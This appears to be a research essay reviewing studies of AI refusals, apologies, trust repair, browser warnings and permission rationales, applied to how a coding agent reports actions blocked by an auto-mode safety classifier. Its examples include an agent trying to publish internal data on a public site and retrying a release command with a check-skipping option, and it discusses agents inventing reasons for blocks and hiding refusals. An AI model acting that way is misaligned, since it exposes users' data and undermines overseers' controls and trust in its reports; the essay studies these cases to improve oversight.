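| None given | 23% | "I can't help with that." | Unstated |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't let me answer that." | The rules or their author |
| Capacity | 1% | "I don't have access to those records." | The model's own limits |

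The models differed a good deal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, gave no reason in 92% of its own. Across all the models, 90% of refusals were outright. The models hardly ever explained before refusing, and they never hedged. They made up for this mainly with help on something else, which they offered in 55% of refusals and provided in 39%.

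A model that gives an ethical rationale, calling a request harmful, presents the refusal as its own judgement. One that gives a policy rationale, citing its guidelines, treats the limit as imposed from outside, which Li and colleagues regard as shirking responsibility. That criticism is fair when the model itself has refused, but it doesn't apply to an agent reporting an outside control's decision, because "auto mode blocked this" correctly names what made the decision. The agent would shirk responsibility only if it failed to acknowledge its own attempt that led to the block.

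The clearest trend is a decline in apologies. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. These figures count expressions of regret and reluctance, such as "I wish I could", as well as "I'm sorry". Other developers' models don't all fit the pattern. Of two models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the smaller apologised in 14% of its refusals and the larger in 61%.

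But the newer refusals are not neutral. As OpenAI's models stopped apologising, they more often judged the request and pointed the user elsewhere. Anthropic's models were already judging requests in early 2024. Even when someone asked about suicide or self-harm, about 40% of the models' refusals expressed moral disapproval. The earlier apologies may not have softened refusals much either. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbot refusals tended to start apologetically and then moralise.

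It is unclear whether developers removed the apologies on purpose or lost them while training for something else. It is also unclear whether users are better or worse off, because Li and colleagues studied only the models' output, not users' reactions. They also chose harmful prompts, so nearly all of these refusals were correct. A model might word a mistaken block differently, for instance by apologizing more when a request looks nearly innocent.

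### What people think of a refusal

Studies of users' reactions mostly measure how people feel about a refusal. Wester and colleagues (2024) ran two studies for *As an AI language model, I cannot*, one on requests a chatbot couldn't meet for technical reasons and one on requests its policies ruled out. They compared baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated denials. The baseline denial was brief and gave no reason. Participants found it significantly more frustrating than the other styles and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else.

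These studies measured liking. They suggest that a message such as "Blocked." would annoy people, and it's plausible that an annoyed user is quicker to lift a block, but no participant had a block to lift. The studies also can't separate the effect of brevity from the effect of giving no reason. The reason seems likely to matter, since *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also links explanations to less negative views of refusal.

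*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that varied whether the refusal was deserved. In it, 480 people in the United States each judged eight pairs of query and response, for a total of 3,840. Every query looked innocent on its own and came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a light-hearted book or looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. The participant then read a prewritten response and rated it on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and several other reactions.

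The responses took five forms:

- A direct refusal said only something like "I can't answer that."
- An explained refusal added the reason.
- A redirection declined and offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave general information without usable detail and didn't mention that it was holding anything back.
- Full compliance answered the question.

Each participant saw every kind of refusal once and a full answer four times. Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Among the refusals, partial compliance rated best and cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. Explained refusals and redirections rated between those two, with explanations slightly ahead, particularly on transparency. Whether a response matched what the participant expected explained far more of the variation in ratings than the motive did.

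Participants did react more negatively to refusals when playing someone malicious than when playing someone with a harmless purpose, so they rated the correct blocks worse than the mistaken ones. They were only acting, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a message by its ratings, because a wording could score well by pleasing people who were rightly blocked.

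Partial compliance is also hard to carry over to an agent. It means giving a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, so its appeal depends on the user not noticing the refusal. If Claude was blocked from uploading a report and summarized it instead without mentioning the upload, the user might be pleased until a colleague asked where the report was. Someone who doesn't know about a block can't judge whether to override it. Offering a useful alternative is still worth copying, and an agent can do it openly by saying that the upload was blocked and asking whether to try the internal drive again.

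Zheng and colleagues then tested how automated scorers rate the same five forms. They used five reward models, which are trained to score answers as human raters would, and GPT-4o. Most of the six rated full or partial compliance higher when the motive was harmless, and direct or explained refusals higher when it was malicious. They often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, whatever the motive, and several ranked direct refusal first for malicious requests. The rankings also differed between scorers. On a second set of requests that looked harmful on the surface, two scorers rated full compliance highest regardless of the motive.

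The researchers see a conflict between what users want and what training rewards, since such scores steer what other models learn to write. That may partly explain why the nine language models they tested seldom complied partially. But a scorer isn't obviously wrong to mark down a deliberately vague answer, and it is questionable to train models towards answers that users like but that hide their own gaps. The result also can't explain why apologies disappeared, because the definitions of the five forms don't mention apology or regret.

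### When a teammate says sorry

Experiments on trust repair come closer to testing regret itself. In these studies, an artificial partner makes a mistake and says something about it, and researchers measure whether people trust it again.

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human‑agent teams*, had 66 people, mostly students, play a game that resembled a military shooter. Participants walked back to base with a virtual robot that told them whether it had detected enemies. Its first advice was correct. Then it reported no enemies and advised the participant to move forward, but an enemy appeared. Shortly afterwards, the robot in every group admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it added "I am really sorry", explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, did both, or added nothing.

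| What the robot said | Participants | p-value for the rise in trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Admission only | 14 | 0.199 |
| Admission and explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| Admission and regret | 16 | 0.056 |
| Admission, explanation and regret | 18 | below 0.001 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial and worked best with an explanation, but their figures support a weaker claim. Regret alone narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so only the combination clearly raised trust. The group that heard both also had more trust to regain, because it had lost more after the enemy appeared than the groups that heard only regret or only an explanation. The robot had treated everyone identically up to then. With groups this small, the gap probably reflects chance differences from random assignment, and people whose trust has dropped unusually low tend to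 regain some of it anyway. At the end, the group that heard neither still trusted the robot more than the group that heard both.

The experiment also asked how likely participants were to follow the robot's next piece of advice. Willingness fell after the mistake, and neither regret nor explanation had a detectable effect on it. This is the closest the study comes to measuring behaviour, but participants only rated their willingness and didn't have to take shelter in the game. The ratings are also a little puzzling, because the paper describes a six-point scale but reports an average of 6.09. Still, the apology may have warmed people towards the robot without making them more willing to follow its advice.

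Two earlier studies found a similar split. In one, cited by Harland and colleagues, an apology restored a robot's likeability but did much less for its perceived intelligence. In the other, cited by Kox and colleagues, messages such as "Sorry, this is not a correct guess" made people feel better about using a computer program but did not change their overall assessment of it.

Some evidence on behaviour comes from a simulated emergency in which people chose whether to follow a robot out of a building. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that fewer people followed the robot if it had tried to repair trust after its failure than if it did so during the emergency. Kox and colleagues likewise report research in which an apology straight after a serious mistake had no effect, but one made when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot worked. A message about a block often arrives just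 when the user has such a decision to make, so an apology in it may have more influence than most of these experiments suggest.

An apology's influence on trust might be unwelcome. Trust-repair researchers usually count recovered trust as a success, because their robot made an isolated mistake and people need to keep working with it. A block means the control has stopped something the agent tried to do, so trusting the agent more can mean trusting the control less. If Claude has just tried to publish unreleased figures, the user ought to trust its judgement about uploads somewhat less for a while. An apology that restores confidence could make the user more willing to override the next block. If the block was a mistake, there may be no lost trust to repair, since the agent did nothing wrong.

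How an agent describes its fault also affects which kind of trust returns. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual soldier or robot through two missions, and in each an explosive went off a few metres ahead. On one mission the partner blamed a sensor that was too weak, and on the other it said it had chosen the quickest route despite the risk. Blaming the sensor restored belief in the partner's ability, integrity and concern for the participant. Belief in its concern rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. After the partner said it had made a choice, belief in its ability recovered somewhat, but belief in its concern fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7.

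Claude's attempt to use a public site was closer to a choice than to a technical fault like a failed sensor. "I made a mistake with the upload" would probably restore more trust than "I picked a public site because the internal drive wasn't working". But the second message is more accurate, and the doubt it leaves about Claude's priorities would be reasonable.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) notes in its summary of the robot literature that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise does more damage than a simpler repair. An agent should therefore not say "it won't happen again" if it could be blocked for the same thing again. Doing something about the problem may work better than talking about it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to repair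 its failure, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

### "I wish I could, but I'm not allowed"

If Claude reports the blocked upload with only this sentence, the user will probably take "not allowed" to mean that Claude lacks permission to use the internal drive, and may change the drive's settings.

The sentence also leaves out who made the rule. If the user wrote it, they can change it, but nothing they say will override auto mode's built-in rule on data exfiltration. "Not allowed" sounds equally final in both cases. Some users would give up on an override they were entitled to make, and others might turn off auto mode because they see no smaller fix, so it's hard to predict whether the sentence would raise or lower the number of overrides.

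"I wish I could" pushes the user toward one outcome because it tells them what the agent wants. Most students who spared the red tower after a written protest mentioned the robot's reluctance when explaining why. When an agent is blocked from fulfilling a request, its wish also matches the user's.

As trust repair, the sentence looks more like a denial than an apology. Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, define a denial as a rejection of blame, usually with an outside reason for what happened. The evidence is mixed on whether people accept such reasons from a machine. In the studies that *WSM-Aware HRI* summarises, apologies that accepted blame did better than denials, and a denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. But in a navigation task described in *When Robots Say No*, blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation. The type of machine may account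 for some of the difference. Kox and colleagues (2021) cite research in which people responded better when a human-like agent blamed itself and when a machine-like one blamed circumstances. A coding agent that chats in the first person could count as either human-like or machine-like.

Even if users accept the excuse, it can't help them judge the block, because Claude could write the same sentence whether the report contained unreleased figures or that morning's press release. "I'm sorry for the delay" doesn't help them either, but at least Claude isn't arguing against the control when it writes that.

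An apology that accepts responsibility works better: "I'm sorry. The internal drive failed, so I tried to publish your report on a public site, and auto mode blocked that. The report is not shared yet. Should I try the drive again?" From these facts, a user whose report contains unreleased figures will see that the block was correct, and a user whose report is a press release will see that publishing it would do no harm. The facts would be just as useful without "I'm sorry."

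If Claude says "I'm sorry" for trying the public upload, it concedes that the attempt was wrong. That's fair if the figures are confidential, but if the report is already public, the apology implies that a mistaken block was correct and may discourage a sensible override. Claude often can't know which is true, and then it's better to give the same facts without apologising.

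## Explaining why the action was blocked

An explanation of the block covers why the control stopped the action, which is separate from why the agent wanted to take it. A bare reason such as "data exfiltration" is seldom enough, because the user still has to find out which data the agent was sending and where.

### What to include

A complete explanation covers the action the agent attempted, the control that stopped it, the harm the control guards against and what the user can do next. For the report that Claude tried to publish, it could run like this:

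| Part | Wording | What the user might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "The upload to the internal drive failed, so I tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site." | Assume that auto mode blocked the internal upload |
| Control | "Auto mode blocked that under its rule against sending internal data outside." | Change the drive's settings, or ask the wrong person for an exception |
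| Harm | "Anyone could have read the report there." | Treat the block as a technical fault |
| Next step | "The report isn't shared yet. I can try the drive again. If you want it public, you can publish it yourself." | Switch off auto mode to get one file out |

At just under sixty words, this message is about five times as long as the neutral one. The extra length is worthwhile mainly because the message names the harm, which the user can check against what they know. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should stop include a very similar case, in which an agent tried to share a script through a public snippet service. The objection was that the user might consider the script confidential. In another example, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In cases like these, the user can often say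 immediately whether the script is confidential or whose job it is.

The right next step depends on the block. Organisations can give auto mode a list of the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, and Anthropic warns that the classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak. If Claude had tried to upload the report to unlisted company storage, the sensible fix would be to add that storage to the list. Adding the public site would be a poor fix, even for a harmless press release, because it could also let later uploads through.

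### Refusals with a reason attached

Nahar, Lee and colleagues report the most detailed test of explained refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each question came with an answer, generated beforehand with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but displayed as if an AI system were typing it. Some answers were true, some were deliberately false, and in four of the five groups a few were refusals.

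The unexplained refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." The explained version added that the system either couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 answers | Reason given | Average satisfaction with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| 2 | No | 1.23 |
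| 2 | Yes | 1.91 |
| 4 | No | 1.24 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.111). The two effects differed significantly, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. But people in the frequent group also read each of the two stock reasons twice, and a reason may sound formulaic the second time. The experiment can't separate the effect of more refusals from the effect of repeated reasons.

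Even the refusals participants liked most scored under 2. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They seem to have valued getting some answer over none. A user whose task has stalled may likewise prefer a risky action that finishes the task to having the action blocked.

Neither refusals nor explanations changed people's overall ratings of the system, except that people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused.

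These refusals concerned missing knowledge rather than safety, and participants couldn't override them. Every question had a known correct answer, so the study couldn't compare warranted refusals with unwarranted ones. It shows that giving a reason can make an occasional refusal less annoying, but it doesn't show that a reason helps people decide what to do about the refusal.

### Warnings that people could override

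Browser security warnings are a much closer match for a block. The browser stops a page from loading, displays a reason and usually lets the user go ahead anyway. Clicking through the warning overrides the block, and browser makers can count how often real users do it.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Warnings about malware and phishing sites, which infect computers or steal passwords, were nearly always correct. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the genuine site. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just set up the site badly.

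| Warning | Reliability | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Nearly always correct | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Nearly always correct | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | Often a false alarm | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people overrode the least reliable warning most often. That may reflect good judgement, but the warnings also differed in wording and appeared for different websites.

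Akhawe and Felt want nobody to click through a warning during a real attack. They describe one view that people should also turn back at false alarms, which pushes site owners to fix their certificates, and another that the warning should tell people enough to recognise a false alarm and dismiss it. Under the second view, the ideal click-through rate for false alarms is 100%, so the ideal override gap (the difference between the rates for false alarms and real attacks) is 100 points. Nobody could measure the actual gap for certificate warnings because the browsers' records didn't show which warnings came from real attacks.

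The records show that the placement of the reason matters. Chrome put the specific certificate problem in the main text, and click-through rates ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an unrecognised issuer. Firefox showed the problem only in a second dialog, where between 80% and 88% of users continued whichever problem it listed. The comparison is slightly biased against Firefox, because users who reached the second dialog had already chosen to continue. Still, users rarely went looking for a reason. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the study opened "Technical Details".

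A stated reason can change what people do without improving their choices. Chrome users were most cautious about expired certificates, and Akhawe and Felt suggest this was because the warning surprised them on a site that had worked before. Yet in *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) cite repeated warnings about an expired but otherwise valid certificate as an example of warnings with little security benefit.

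### A redesign that worked without being understood

In 2014 Google tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. The old text described a certificate from an issuer that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text warned that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information from the site, such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tested old and new warning text in short surveys. One survey asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the old text, 37.7% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, and the rest chose malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, about the same as if they had guessed between the two answers. Most people also greatly overestimated how much of their data was at risk, whichever text they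 read.

The team then ran a field experiment in test versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition. The new design put the safe choice on a bright blue button and moved the link for proceeding behind another link marked "Advanced".

| Text | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

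The new text made almost no difference in the old design, but changing the design while keeping the text the same raised the share of warnings that users heeded by 26 percentage points. After Google released the grey version, that share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. People behaved more cautiously because the page steered them towards caution, although most still didn't understand the threat.

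The experiment compared two explanations that people understood poorly, and the simpler one left out the technical cause. A message that people did understand might have more effect, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless.

It is also unclear how much of the extra caution was useful. Suppose that 5 of every 100 certificate warnings are for real attacks and that the redesign made people equally more cautious about all warnings. For every 100 warnings, the 27-point rise from the old warning to the new one would then protect one or two more people from an attack and turn away 26 from safe sites. That could still be worthwhile, since an attack can harm someone far more than visiting a website would benefit them, but it would not change the override gap.

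When a coding agent explains a block, the wording may matter less than the options shown with it. If users can lift the block with one keystroke, many will decide before they finish reading the explanation.

### Reasons about this case

People find a warning harder to believe when it is about a website they know. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) examined 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones. Nearly all these warnings were correct, so people who trusted a familiar site over the warning were usually wrong.

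In a survey by the same team, people imagined seeing a malware warning on YouTube. One participant wrote, "I'd assume that the malware block is in error." Some opened a link to more information and found a general security guide or a confusing technical page. They chose to proceed as often as everyone else. Several had wanted to know why Chrome had flagged this particular site.

Almuhimedi and colleagues recommend a special warning for well-known sites that says the site is usually safe but someone has temporarily compromised it. The existing warning already said that a site could be dangerous even if earlier visits had been safe, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people had missed that sentence or read it and not believed it.

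A developer who uses the public code-sharing site every day might dismiss Claude's block for the same reason. If Claude says "Auto mode blocked an untrusted site," the developer could correctly reply that the site is trustworthy and still miss the problem. Claude would explain the problem better by saying "Anyone could have read the report there." An agent can also be this specific more easily than a browser can, because it knows which file it was sending and why the first upload failed.

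Two incidents in February 2013 suggest that people listen to what others tell them about a warning. In both, trouble at an advertising network set off malware warnings on popular websites. In the first, the advertising company called the warnings a false alarm, and Chrome users clicked through 15% of them that day. In the second, five days later, news outlets urged people to heed the warnings, and users clicked through 8%. The researchers acknowledge that two days are only anecdotal evidence. But an agent reporting a block is in a position somewhat like that of the news outlets, because the user often learns about the block from the agent.

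Users might also want to know how certain the control's judgement is. Google (2024) divided Chrome's download warnings into "suspicious" and "dangerous", with more detailed text and different colours and icons. It reports that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them faster. It gives no figures, and the explanation alone may not account for the result, because the text and design changed together.

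### What repetition does

Habituation means paying less attention to something after seeing it repeatedly. In a brain-imaging study that Weinberger and Felt describe, people did less visual processing of a security dialog after a single exposure, and much less after thirteen. False alarms do further damage because people learn from them that the warning is usually wrong.

Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate warning fastest, half the time within about 1.7 seconds. For the rarer expired-certificate warning, the median was 2.7 seconds. Neither is long enough to read a sixty-word explanation, so an agent that expects hurried readers should say what it tried to do in the first sentence.

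Weinberger and Felt tested whether people would heed more of Chrome's warnings if the same ones came back less often. Chrome used to discard an override when the user closed the browser, so the same warning kept coming back. They had Chrome store overrides for periods ranging from one day to three months, and recorded 1.6 million warnings. With the three-month setting, people heeded 75% of warnings, up from 56% under the old policy. When a warning returned after an earlier override, people heeded it 26% of the time, up from 16%. The researchers call this regret, and it suggests that some of the stored overrides had been mistakes. Google chose a one-week setting, under which people heeded 70% of all warnings and 21% of those they had previously overridden.

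Part of that improvement comes from counting fewer repeated warnings. Someone who overrides the same harmless warning nine times and heeds a different one once has heeded 10% of warnings. If the browser remembers the first override, the same person sees only two warnings and heeds 50%, without becoming any more attentive.

Habituation may not be the main problem with modern warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users heeded or ignored them for many reasons that depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. The redesigned certificate warning also stayed effective for months, perhaps because most users saw it at most once a month.

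Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports blocks in an average of one session in ten at Gusto, which is probably rare enough that most users will keep noticing them. But some users meet the same mistaken block every day, and better wording won't help them much. They need a narrow rule that stops the block from recurring, perhaps one that expires after a week, as Chrome's overrides do.

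### When the agent doesn't know the reason

When an action is blocked, the agent often receives only the name of a rule, which a language model can easily expand into a full and plausible reason. Suppose Claude writes, "Auto mode blocked this because the report contains unreleased figures." According to Anthropic, the classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands, so it couldn't have used the report's text unless that text appeared in a command or in one of the user's messages.

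An invented reason for a block does the most harm to users who check it, and can mislead them more than no explanation would. For example, an AI might say it was blocked from publishing a report because of the figures in it, when the report has no figures but does name confidential clients. A user who checks will see that the reason is wrong, conclude that the block is a mistake and publish the report. An invented technical reason, such as the site rejecting the file, is worse, because the user won't realise there is a safety question.

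Refusals raise the same doubt, even though the model itself does the blocking. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues and sorted the reasons they gave for declining. The study found one of the refusal patterns inconsistent, and it treats the stated reasons as language the models learned to use when refusing, not as an account of why they refused. Li and colleagues found that some older models mostly used a fixed sentence, whereas newer models more often give a reason. Of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals, 72% were identical. The fixed sentence didn't explain the refusal to users, but it also couldn't mislead them about the cause.

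User ratings would be unlikely to reveal that a reason was invented. In their experiment, Nahar and colleagues assigned the two reasons to questions by rotation, regardless of the models' knowledge, and satisfaction with rare refusals still rose.

An agent can avoid the problem by separating what the control reported from its own guess: "Auto mode gave only the rule's name, data exfiltration. The site is public, so that may be why." It can also state the consequence without claiming to know why the action was blocked. "Anyone could have read the report there" is true whatever triggered the block, while "auto mode blocked that, because anyone could have read it there" is a guess, although a good one. Developers could reduce the guessing by giving the agent more to report. The classifier's second stage already writes out its reasoning before it decides, and a sentence of that would often be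 enough.

### When a true reason invites another try

An accurate reason can still distract a user from the decision they need to make. Suppose an AI is blocked from uploading a report and says, "Auto mode blocked this because the site isn't on your list of trusted destinations." That could be true, but it makes the block look like a formality, so the user may simply add the site to the list without considering whether the report is confidential.

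*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that GPT-4.1 often declined to repeat a passage on the grounds that it was too long, so the researchers sent a shorter one. Most users would reasonably do the same, but if length was not the real obstacle, the explanation led the researchers to fix the wrong problem.

A product's controls can also encourage the user to approve a blocked action. In Claude Code's menu of recent denials, pressing "r" retries an action with manual approval, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide. A user who has just read that the action was blocked because an entry was missing from an allowlist may press the key as a formality.

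Sometimes the user needs an invitation to retry. In the example of the cancelled job, Claude could write, "I can't tell whether this job is yours. Is it?" A user who recognises the job can confirm it, and one who doesn't has a reason to stop. For the report, the equivalent question is "Has this report already been published?" rather than "Should I add this site to your trusted list?" These questions are useful because they are about the fact that determines whether the block was correct, though users can still answer them carelessly.

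### When an explanation should widen the override gap

An explanation is most likely to widen the gap between override rates for false alarms and for correct blocks when it reminds the user of information the control didn't have. "Anyone could have read the report there" does this, so it should lower the override rate when the figures are unreleased and raise it when the press release is already out. The browser studies couldn't test this directly because none recorded which certificate warnings were false alarms, but it is the most plausible way for wording to improve users' decisions, not just change how cautious they are.

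The effect should be weaker when the user wants the action enough to accept the harm, or when the harm would fall on someone else. It may disappear when the user can't judge the harm. In another of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips checks. Auto mode is meant to block this because it could affect shared systems. A developer may not know who depends on those systems, and wouldn't learn it from a clear account of the danger. They would probably judge the block by whether the last few were mistaken. In that case, the agent would help most by offering to find out why the check failed, or by naming a colleague who would know.

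## Explaining why the AI wanted to act

A rationale is a statement of why the requester, whether an app or an AI agent, wants to act. It differs from an explanation of the block, which covers why the control stopped the action. In the running example, "Auto mode blocked that under its rule against sending internal data outside" explains the block. "The internal drive failed, and your colleagues could have opened the report on the public site" is a rationale for the upload.

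Not every reason Claude gives for an action helps the user judge it. Suppose Claude is blocked from uploading a user's report to a public site. "The site is public" may be why Claude chose the site and is probably also why the upload was blocked, so it can count for or against publishing, depending on the report. "I need this to finish your report" favours publishing whatever the report contains. An agent could write that about almost anything it attempts, so the user learns nothing about this upload.

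An honest rationale can weaken the agent's case for acting. In the example of the cancelled job, the agent could write, "I took this to be your job because its name was the closest match." Most people would check the name before letting the deletion go ahead. "You asked me to cancel your job" is just as true, but it hides that the agent guessed which job the user meant.

### Reasons on phone permission requests

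Most of the evidence on how people respond to rationales comes from permission requests on phones. An app has to ask before it can use the camera, the microphone or the phone's location, and its developer can add a sentence explaining what the access is for. These requests are approval prompts rather than blocks, because no control has stopped the app.

On iPhones, developers call the added sentence a purpose string. In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (2014), Tan, Nguyen and colleagues showed 772 smartphone users screenshots of requests with and without one. According to Xu's summary of the same title, people approved 74% of the requests with a purpose string and 66% of those without. Participants also saw a request from an invented app, Party Planner, with one of 14 strings. They rated some strings better than others, but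 approval did not differ significantly between them.

The study was too small to show that people want a reason but don't care what it is. Even if everyone in the study saw a Party Planner request, only about 55 people saw each string. With groups of that size, a difference of ten points or more between a good reason and a poor one could go undetected.

A much larger experiment found no benefit from giving a reason. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, asked 2,579 Android users in the United States to respond to location requests from an invented wallpaper app, local news app and ride-share app. Participants saw either no reason, a detailed reason, a reason that mentioned advertising, or an uninformative one ("Your location is needed for app functionality").

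None of the reasons had a detectable effect on whether people allowed access, but the type of app had a very large effect. People refused the wallpaper app 42.9% of the time, the news app 16.9% and the ride-share app 2.4%. This was a sensible distinction, since a ride-share app clearly has a use for a location and a wallpaper app has none, though more than half still let the wallpaper app have their location. There is no sign that a detailed reason helped people tell the two apart, as it should have.

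Many participants probably never read the reason, since only 32% could pick out the last one they had seen. Berke and Johnson repeated the analysis on the 829 people who could, using the ride-share request they had just answered, and again found no effect. That check is limited because nearly everybody allowed the ride-share app, which left little room for a reason to raise that share.

*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) found that people allowed many more permission requests when an app gave a reason and asked at the relevant moment. The study gave 473 people a goal, such as holding a conference call, and a clickable mock-up of an app that would need a permission to achieve it. The app asked either at launch or when the person reached the feature that needed the permission, with or without a rationale. People allowed 74% of requests made at launch without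 a rationale, and 92% of those made at the relevant moment with one. The paper's odds ratios imply about 89% for a rationale at launch and about 81% for good timing alone, so the rationale had a larger effect than the timing.

The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the conflict. In the mock-up apps, the rationale appeared in its own window before the phone's standard request, and each person saw requests with and without one, so a missing rationale may have stood out. Berke and Johnson put the reason inside the request, where people are used to skipping over text. Their three apps were also familiar types whose need for a location, or lack of one, was easy to guess. A rationale is more useful when people can't tell why an app is making a request.

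Even in the mock-up apps, people did not read closely. When asked what the rationale had said, participants answered correctly 49% of the time. The more important finding for AI agents is that 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the rationale, when the app's developer had. Someone who makes that mistake takes the requester's argument for a neutral party's opinion. Claude Code users could make the same mistake, because Claude's message and auto mode's notice appear in the same terminal window.

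### Refusals that went uncounted

In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) had 1,719 people in ten countries and regions keep a monitoring app on their own Android phones for 30 days. The app recorded about 36,000 permission decisions. People denied 7.1% of requests when an explanation came before the request, compared with 15.4% when there was none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of permission and for differences between people and between apps.

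The study was observational, so developers who explain their requests may differ from those who don't in ways that the adjustment missed. Cao and colleagues also note that the count missed some refusals. Many apps show their explanation on their own screen, with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now". If the user taps "Not now", the app usually doesn't send the official request, so the monitoring app had no denial to record. The researchers checked the English-language screens by hand and found 540 such refusals.

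They left these refusals out of the comparison because the behaviour affected only 15% of the apps. But 15% is also the share of apps that gave explanations, so all the missing refusals belong to the group with explanations. The 7.1% refusal rate for that group is based on about 1,800 requests, or roughly 130 denials. Adding the 540 missing refusals would raise the rate to about 28%, well above the 15.4% for requests without an explanation. This estimate is rough, since some people may have tapped "Not now" and allowed the same request a week later. Still, it isn't safe to conclude from the study that explanations halve refusals, because some of the drop must come from reluctant people leaving before the official request appeared.

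An app's explanation screen gave people an extra chance to turn back, and hundreds did. These refusals suggest that when an AI agent explains why it wanted to act, the explanation can also lead people to say no, if it comes with an easy way to do so.

### Promises, politeness and purposes

In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested which wordings make a difference when an app explains why it wants a permission. They first collected rationales from popular Android apps and coded 720 sentences by hand. Of these, 58% named a specific feature, 12% were vague and 30% gave no purpose. They then combined the common elements into 320 different wordings and showed each of 960 people four of them, one each for the camera, microphone, location and storage. Participants chose "allow" or "deny" and rated how informed, satisfied and in control they felt about each choice.

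The table gives each ingredient's effect on the odds of approval (approvals divided by denials). A ratio above 1 means the wording raised approval. Only ratios marked with an asterisk were statistically significant.

| Wording | Compared with | Odds ratio | How people felt about their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We would like access…" | "Camera permission is needed…" | 0.71* | No clear change |
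| A specific purpose, such as scanning documents | "…to work correctly" | 1.12 | More informed, more satisfied |
| "Without this permission, you cannot…" | The same purpose put positively | 0.97 | More satisfied |
| A promise that no personal data leaves the phone | No addition | 1.43* | More informed, more in control |
| A reminder that the user can change the setting later | No addition | 1.28* | More in control |
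| A pointer to the privacy policy | No addition | 1.07 | More informed |

For a typical participant, the plainest wording had about a 64% chance of approval. The promise would raise that to about 72%, and "We would like" would lower it to about 56%. These shifts are modest, and all the wordings together, along with people's privacy concerns and past experience, accounted for only 5% of the variation in decisions. The study also tested nine wording differences against four outcomes, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. The pointer to the privacy policy only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

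The researchers suspect that "We would like" made the permission sound optional. That is plausible, but "We need" also had a ratio below 1 (0.80, not significant), so people may have been reacting partly to the company making the request in its own voice. An agent that writes "I'd like to publish the report" might get fewer approvals than one that writes "publishing the report requires your approval". The first wording makes it clearer that the user can say no.

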